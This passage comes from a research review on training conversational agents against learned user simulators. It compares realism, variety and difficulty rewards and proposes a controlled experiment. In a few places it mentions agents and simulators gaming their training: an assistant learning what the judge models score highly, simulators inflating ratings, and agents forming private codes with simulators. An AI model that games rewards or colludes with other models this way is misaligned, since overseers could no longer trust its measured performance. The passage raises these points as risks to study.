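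The adversary here is an agent that looks for inaccuracies in the simulator. It gains a lot from a simulated customer who accepts any offer described as final when real customers would hang up, but nothing from one who withholds his identity as often as real customers do. The usual adversarial simulator, by contrast, is rewarded when the agent fails, whether or not real users would cause the failure.

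The method repeats four steps:

1. The adversary acts in the real environment and records what happens.
2. A critic, here a kind of discriminator, estimates where the simulator is wrong.
3. The simulator trains on the new data.
4. The adversary learns to reach situations where the estimated error is large.

In practice, the adversary also earns reward for doing the task well. Otherwise, it could focus on irrelevant prediction errors, such as those about how a robot moves after falling over. A dialogue version would need the same reward, since an agent that wrote gibberish would quickly get replies the simulator couldn't predict.

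The theory also shows why old data can fail. Suppose no situation arises more than κ times as often with the new agent as in the old data. The upper bound on the gap between real and simulated success then grows in proportion to κ. If a request for a full list makes up 20% of the new agent's messages and 1% of the old agent's, κ is at least 20. If the old agent never made such a request, the theory gives no guarantee.

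In five simulated physical systems, the method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, compared with a simulator trained on a fixed, biased dataset. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside learned simulators for four control tasks, and these policies came close to the best possible performance in all four. When the simulators were instead trained on data collected by a policy that only tried to do the task well, the resulting policies failed in three of the four tasks. This suggests that recording people with the current agent may not be enough, because that agent may not yet have found the simulator's weaknesses.

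These tasks are very different from conversation, and the experiments don't include language models. Each method used a million steps in the "real" environment, which was itself a physics program. At ten user messages per conversation, a million steps would be 100,000 conversations with people.

### Collecting fresh conversations during training

People can supply only a small part of the conversations an agent needs for training. A run with 600 updates, 32 tasks per update and eight conversations per task would need 153,600 conversations. The whole ConvApparel dataset would be enough for 16 of those updates. At ten minutes per conversation, collecting a dataset of that size would take about 690 hours of participants' time.

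Checking the simulator takes much less data than replacing it. About 100 conversations with people are enough to estimate the agent's success rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 385 to within 5. The developer can then run the simulator on the same tasks and compare the rates. The developer can also use these conversations to measure the probability that the human model assigns to people's replies to the current agent. If that probability is well below its level for replies to the old agent, the KL penalty is based on poor predictions of how people reply now.

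No published experiment shows how often developers would need fresh data. A fixed schedule would probably waste effort, since an agent can change a lot in one stretch of training and little in the next. A better approach would be to run a small check at each major checkpoint and collect a larger set of data when the check fails. Old recordings would remain useful for situations that the new agent still creates.

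A small budget would be better spent if people answered only where several simulators disagreed about what a customer would say next. Each person could read the conversation so far and write the next message. But ConvApparel gives a reason to doubt this shortcut, because people who read a transcript were poor at judging how frustrated the shopper had been. Someone who has just received ten useless replies may answer differently from someone who has only read them.

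A company with live customers can collect complete conversations as part of its normal service, but Tennenholtz and colleagues note that this exposes customers to an untested agent. To reduce the risk, the company could start by giving the agent a small share of low-stakes requests and letting customers switch to a human at any time. It would then learn little about how people respond when the stakes are high.

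## Which objective produces agents that work with new users

The best test of a simulator's reward is how well agents trained with that simulator work with new users. Developers can train one agent with each simulator, then test the agents on new simulated users and, preferably, on people. Several research groups have done this, but most compared frozen simulators. Their results show which kinds of simulated user train agents well, but are only indirect evidence of which reward would make a co-evolving simulator behave that way.

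### When the simulated user keeps giving the typical reply

Yu and colleagues argue that agents transfer poorly to new users because of what they call simulator collapse. A language model playing a user tends to respond in its most typical way, even where real users would say many different things. The agent then learns a narrow strategy that works on that type of response. Yu and colleagues also formalise this argument.

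Suppose an agent asks people to donate to a charity, and 40% of real people donate only after hearing facts about the charity's work, 35% only after hearing a personal story, and 25% only if the agent suggests a small amount. The agent can either always give facts or first ask what matters to the person and then choose its approach. Asking first succeeds 80% of the time with each type of person.

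| Simulated users in training | Success if the agent always gives facts | Success if it asks first | What the agent learns | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% want facts | 95% | 80% | Give facts | 40% |
| 95% want facts, but half of all users refuse regardless | 48% | 40% | Give facts | 40% |
| A third of each type | 33% | 80% | Ask first | 80% |
| Same mix as real people | 40% | 80% | Ask first | 80% |

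An agent does better by asking first once fewer than 80% of the simulated users want facts. A simulator can therefore teach the agent to ask first even if its proportion of such users is quite unrealistic. A simulator that merely refuses more often makes the task harder without teaching the agent anything new.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. Verbalized Sampling keeps the simulator's weights fixed. The simulator writes out several possible replies with their probabilities, and the software draws one. Co-Training trains the agent together with a population of simulators, so that no single simulator's habits dominate. They tested both on charity persuasion, τ²-bench and the collaboration benchmark CooperBench. Compared with training against one simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success with unseen simulators by up to 9% and Co-Training by up to 14%. A study with people found similar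 gains.

This is the most direct evidence that training the simulator alongside the agent can help with real users. But the main comparison changes the number of simulators and whether they learn, not what they are rewarded for, so it doesn't show whether a cooperative, adversarial or realism reward is better. The best gain from sampling alone was nearly two-thirds of the best gain from Co-Training. Attributing the rest to the simulators' learning would require comparing Co-Training with a frozen population of the same size.

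Using a population of simulators wouldn't remove the incentives for private codes and refusals either. An agent that could recognise each simulator by its style could develop a separate code with each.

### The same training with four different users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues ran a well-controlled comparison of frozen simulators. They used GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter chat assistant in conversations of up to five user messages, and two language models scored each conversation. Every simulator started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One role-played a user, another did so after a real person's opening message, and a third received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The last was trained to imitate users' messages from WildChat.

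The second column of the next table gives the untrained assistant's score with each simulated user, and the other columns give results after training. WildBench is a set of 1,024 real requests to chatbots, each with a checklist of requirements. The unseen simulator imitates WildChat users from a later period, who talked to different assistants.

| User in training | Untrained assistant's score with this user | WildBench requirements met | Score with the unseen simulator |
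|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Role-play | 68.5 | 53.6% | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 63.3 | 56.6% | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Imitation of real users | 60.9 | **61.5%** | **82.8** |

The assistant trained with the imitation user did best on both tests. It also matched or beat each of the other assistants when talking with the simulator that assistant had trained with.

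Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people for writing tasks, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Each person compared two assistants' replies side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. People preferred the assistant trained with the imitation user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with simple role-play 57.3% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with role-play to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no clear difference.

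So the imitation user, trained on human data, was a much better practice partner than a model simply told to act like a user. It is less clear how much better it is than a carefully designed role-playing user, because the study with people left out the assistants trained with real opening messages and with personas. On WildBench, the imitation user's advantage over simple role-play was 12.9 percentage points in creative writing but not statistically significant in maths or coding. Yusuf Rossi's exchange may be more like the maths problems, because it has one correct database state.

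The study also gives a reason to be careful with tests on unseen simulators. Training with simple role-play raised the assistant's score on such a test from 61.1 to 73.0, but people saw no improvement. The tasks were different, which may explain part of the discrepancy. A more likely cause is that the language models that scored the test had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant could have learned to produce responses that they score highly. The unseen simulator still ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did.

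Using a more capable model as the simulator improved the trained assistant when the simulator was an imitation user, but made no clear difference when it was a role-playing user with personas. Moving the role-playing user to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model raised the share of WildBench requirements the assistant met from 57.7% to 59.2%, which is within the margin of error. Increasing the imitation user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised that share from 60.7% to 64.8%. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *UserRL* that using GPT-4o as the simulated user made training easier, but that a cheaper open model also produced agents that transferred.

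A later paper, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit from imitation. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators. The assistant met 28.8% of WildBench requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a prompted user and 40.6% after training with one that imitated people. Adding private thoughts and ratings to the imitation user raised this to 41.1%. Training with the prompted user therefore added eleven points, and changing the simulated user added only about one more. All these conversations began with a real person's message, which may have removed some of the prompted user's disadvantage. The simulators were also much smaller than Suh and colleagues'.

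Naous and colleagues also used the simulated user's private ratings, instead of the outside judge, to reward the agent. The agent then reached 41.4% with less than half the compute. In co-evolution, though, a simulator rewarded for the agent's success could inflate those ratings.

### Training the simulator in 13 difficult behaviours

MIMESIS is an attempt to make a simulator realistic and demanding at once. Phan and colleagues trained it in three stages:

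1. It learned to predict users' messages in conversations between people and assistants.
2. It trained on ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people explained why they had sent each message and how they had reacted to the assistant's reply. The simulator learned to write a private thought of this kind before each message.
3. It trained with GRPO on a mixture of tasks that involve simulating people, including one that rewards 13 difficult behaviours found in ThoughtTrace.

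The 13 behaviours include judging the agent by criteria the user hasn't stated, gradually adding demands, and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The simulator practises them by playing a customer with an assigned behaviour who talks to a frozen support agent. Its reward combines scores for showing the behaviour, choosing a suitable moment, sounding natural and staying consistent with the task. It loses reward if it describes the behaviour instead of acting it out. The scenario must also support the behaviour, so a customer can withhold only information he has, and an impossible request must conflict with a stated policy.

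None of the four scores depends on whether the agent fails, and people decided in advance which difficulties were worth including.

Phan and colleagues then froze MIMESIS and used it to train agents. They compared these agents with others trained by the same method with GPT-5.5 as the user. The test covered eight interactive environments, three of which were new to the agents, and nine other language models played the user. Agents trained with MIMESIS scored 29.54 on average, compared with 26.10 for those trained with GPT-5.5, and they scored higher with each of the nine users.

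Using the simulator's private thoughts in training raised the average further, to 31.09. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's thought and next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training gives more weight to the parts of the agent's reply that become more likely once the agent has seen the note. The finished agent works without these notes.

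In one of the nine comparisons, GPT-5.6 played the user, and the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 31.10 while the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.85. If success depended mainly on how familiar the user was, training with GPT-5.5 should have been an advantage. Training with MIMESIS seems to have taught the agent something more general, or to have given it more failures to learn from.

Agreement among the nine simulated users is weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be, because all nine tested the same trained agents. If one agent had a lucky training run, it would tend to do better with every user. Phan and colleagues did not test the agents with people. Their comparison also can't show how much the 13 behaviours contributed, because MIMESIS and GPT-5.5 differ in almost every other way.

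### Making the user harder by removing information

A user can also become harder to serve without becoming more realistic. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues had a cooperative simulator write its reply, then replaced random sentences with an "inaudible" marker before the agent read it. The simulator wasn't told which sentences were replaced, and its goal, knowledge and instructions stayed the same.

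The next table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO. ToolWOZ is a set of booking tasks, and "masked" means each sentence had a 40% chance of being removed.

| Replies in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, masked replies | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, masked replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
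| Masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Practice with masked replies did not make the agent better at handling them. Bao and colleagues also tried mixing full and masked replies, and removing more sentences as training went on. Neither gave a gain larger than the noise between runs, which reached 6.1 points across three runs of one set-up.

Part of the reason is that the agent could do little about much of this difficulty. In 150 ToolWOZ conversations where a needed fact seemed to have gone missing, restoring the user's reply raised success by 11.0 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, and only 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Telling agents to expect incomplete replies made them ask five times as often after a masked reply but changed success by less than 2 points in either direction.

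The training method mattered too. GRPO gives every message in a conversation the same credit, so a good question in a failed conversation counts as a mistake. Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, has the agent write down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. It then compares messages from different attempts that reached the same situation. When tested on ToolWOZ with masked replies, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 81.5% of the time if its STAGPO training had used masked replies and 80.8% if it had used full ones. For a 2-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 76.8% and 72.9%. Training with a difficult user may therefore appear not to help under one method and to help modestly under another.

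### Personas that cover the range of real users

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) aimed to make simulated users both realistic and varied while keeping each task fixed. They had a language model repeatedly edit a program that writes Persona Policies, which are extra instructions about the simulated user's tone, pace and willingness to share information. This search started from four traits (terseness, skepticism, frustration and ambiguity) and could revise them.

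Each version of the program wrote several personas for a task, and each persona then held a conversation with a fixed agent. The software reduced the user's side of the conversation to 19 numbers, such as the average message length and how often the user pushed back. A classifier used these numbers to estimate how likely the user was to be human. A second score measured coverage:

coverage = 1 − (R + P) / 2D

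Here R is the average distance from each real user to the nearest persona, P is the average distance from each persona to the nearest real user, and D is the average distance between real users. The score can't fall below zero. R is large when the personas miss some kinds of real user, and P is large when some personas behave unlike any real user. A program that wrote ten copies of one convincing customer could pass the classifier but would have a large R. The coverage score also discourages personas that pass the classifier but are far from any real user.

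Annotators took the resulting simulated users for human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the default simulators. When people talked with the agents live, fine-tuning on conversations with these personas raised task success by 23% over the default baselines, a larger practical gain than most in this field. The gain may not come from realism alone, because the personas were also more varied than the default user and probably more difficult, since default simulators tend to be easier to serve than people.

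*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also provides evidence that training with varied users helps. The researchers trained some persuaders only with listeners who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and others with a mixture of listener types. Persuaders trained with the mixture changed listeners' beliefs more on held-out cases. Example conversations suggest that they learned to anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully. But the mixture was meant to represent human reasoning, so it may have been more realistic as well as more varied.

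### Realism, variety or difficulty

These studies agree that the usual prompted simulator is a poor teacher, but an agent could gain from a better one for three reasons. More realistic users teach habits that suit people. More varied users prevent the agent from relying on one kind of reply. Harder users leave it more failures to learn from. Most of the comparisons changed more than one of these at once:

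| Study | What differed between the training users | Did the simulator learn alongside the agent? | Did people test the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Mainly variety | In Co-Training only | Yes |
| Suh and colleagues | Realism, variety and difficulty | No | Yes |
| Naous and colleagues | Mainly realism | No | No |
| Phan and colleagues | Realism, variety and difficulty | No | No |
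| Bao and colleagues | Difficulty, from missing information | No | No |
| Chopra and colleagues | Realism and variety, probably difficulty | No | Yes |

Difficulty alone is the explanation with the weakest support. Bao and colleagues come closest to isolating its effect, and they found no reliable benefit under GRPO. In SEAD, adapting the difficulty added only 1.8 points. But each test used a particular kind of difficulty, and the masked sentences left the agent with little to learn. A user who mentions a second item late is also harder to serve, but the agent can overcome that difficulty by asking.

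In Suh and colleagues' results, the harder a user was for the untrained assistant, the better the assistant trained with that user did on WildBench, although the two middle users were nearly tied. The imitation user was both the most realistic and the hardest, so either realism or difficulty could explain why the assistant trained with it did best.

The case for variety is stronger. Verbalized Sampling improved transfer without retraining the simulator on human data. In Zeng and colleagues' earlier experiment, raising the same simulator's temperature produced an agent that transferred better to another simulated user. The agent also earned lower rewards when training with the more varied user, so difficulty may have contributed to that result, but it's hard to see why random wording would make a user more realistic.

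Realism seems to provide a benefit beyond variety, though the evidence is less direct. Suh and colleagues used hand-written personas to make the role-playing user more varied, but the resulting assistant still did worse than the one trained with the imitation user. Larger imitation users also predicted real people's messages better and produced better assistants. However, they may also reproduce more of the variety among real users, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of realism from that of variety.

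Variety and realism also overlap, since a simulator that always plays the same believable customer misrepresents a varied population. A simulator can add variety by matching the range of real behaviour or by including behaviour that real users never show. Chopra and colleagues' method could test which better prepares agents for new users. A developer could evolve one set of personas to resemble real users and another to be equally varied without regard to realism. After adjusting the tasks so that an untrained agent succeeded equally often with both sets, the developer could train one agent on each set and test both agents with real users.

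This evidence counts most clearly against a purely cooperative objective, which doesn't reward the simulator for staying varied and can reward it for becoming more predictable. It gives some support to a realism reward, provided that the reward measures coverage of the whole range of users and not just the plausibility of each message. It is much less informative about adversarial rewards and difficulty targets, because most of these simulators never received a reward that depended on the agent's results. EAU did adapt its simulated user during training, but the benefit of those edits is unconfirmed.

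### An experiment that would compare the rewards directly

A direct comparison would change only the simulator's reward. It would start with one agent and one simulator that had learned to imitate customers of the service in question. A program would check every outcome, so that no simulator could declare its own success. Copies of the simulator would then train alongside copies of the agent under four rewards:

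| Reward | What the simulator earns | Without a KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | S | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Adversarial | −S | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| Difficulty target | 4p(1 − p) | Group 5 | Group 6 |
| Realism | H, from a discriminator retrained during the run | Group 7 | Group 8 |

The penalty would keep the simulator close to the imitation model it started from. Even without the penalty, group 7 would have a discriminator trained on human data to push its simulator toward realistic behavior, so comparing groups 7 and 8 would test whether adding the penalty helps.

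For a fairer comparison, the researchers would adjust β in each group until the penalised simulators had moved about equally far from the imitation model. The rewards vary by different amounts, so the same β could barely affect one simulator and keep another from changing much. If a simulator barely moved even with little penalty, the researchers would report the difference.

A ninth group would train with the frozen starting simulator. All groups should use the same total compute, including compute for training simulators and discriminators, so the frozen group would get more agent training. Otherwise, a co-evolving simulator could outperform the frozen one simply because its group used more compute.

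One more control would show whether adapting to a particular agent matters. The researchers would save the simulator at regular intervals while it trained with one agent, then train a fresh agent with the saved versions in order. If the fresh agent did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the sequence of users and not from the simulator's response to the weaknesses of the agent being trained. A developer could then reuse one sequence for many agents.

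The researchers would also need to measure how the simulators changed. At each checkpoint, they could estimate realism with a newly trained discriminator, variety from the spread of the simulator's behaviour, and difficulty from the success rate of an agent that never changed. The learning agent's own success rate can't measure difficulty, since a fall could mean either a harder user or a worse agent. The researchers could then see which of the three properties best predicted the agents' success with people across all the groups.

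The result could also depend on when the agents are tested. In a preliminary experiment by Bao and colleagues, agents trained with a smaller and a larger simulator each did better with their own simulator after four passes through the tasks. After eight passes, this pattern had reversed. Researchers should therefore test each group of agents with unseen simulators at several checkpoints, and decide in advance how to choose the agents that people will test.

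Those people should bring their own requests where possible, and they should not know which agent they are using. Each group would need about 350 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Nine groups would need about 3,200 conversations, or about 530 hours at ten minutes each. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly four times as many conversations.

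More conversations can't compensate for too few training runs. If the three runs in each group varied as much as Bao and colleagues' runs did, random variation in training alone would leave a margin of error of about 6 points either way on the difference between two groups. Even three runs per group would require 27 training runs, not counting the control with saved simulators.

A smaller first experiment could compare three groups: the frozen simulator, group 4 (the adversarial reward with a KL penalty) and group 7 (the realism reward). It would need nine training runs and about 175 hours of conversations with people. Comparing the frozen group with the other two would test whether co-evolution is worth doing, and comparing groups 4 and 7 would test whether rewarding the simulator for the agent's failures helps beyond keeping it close to real users.
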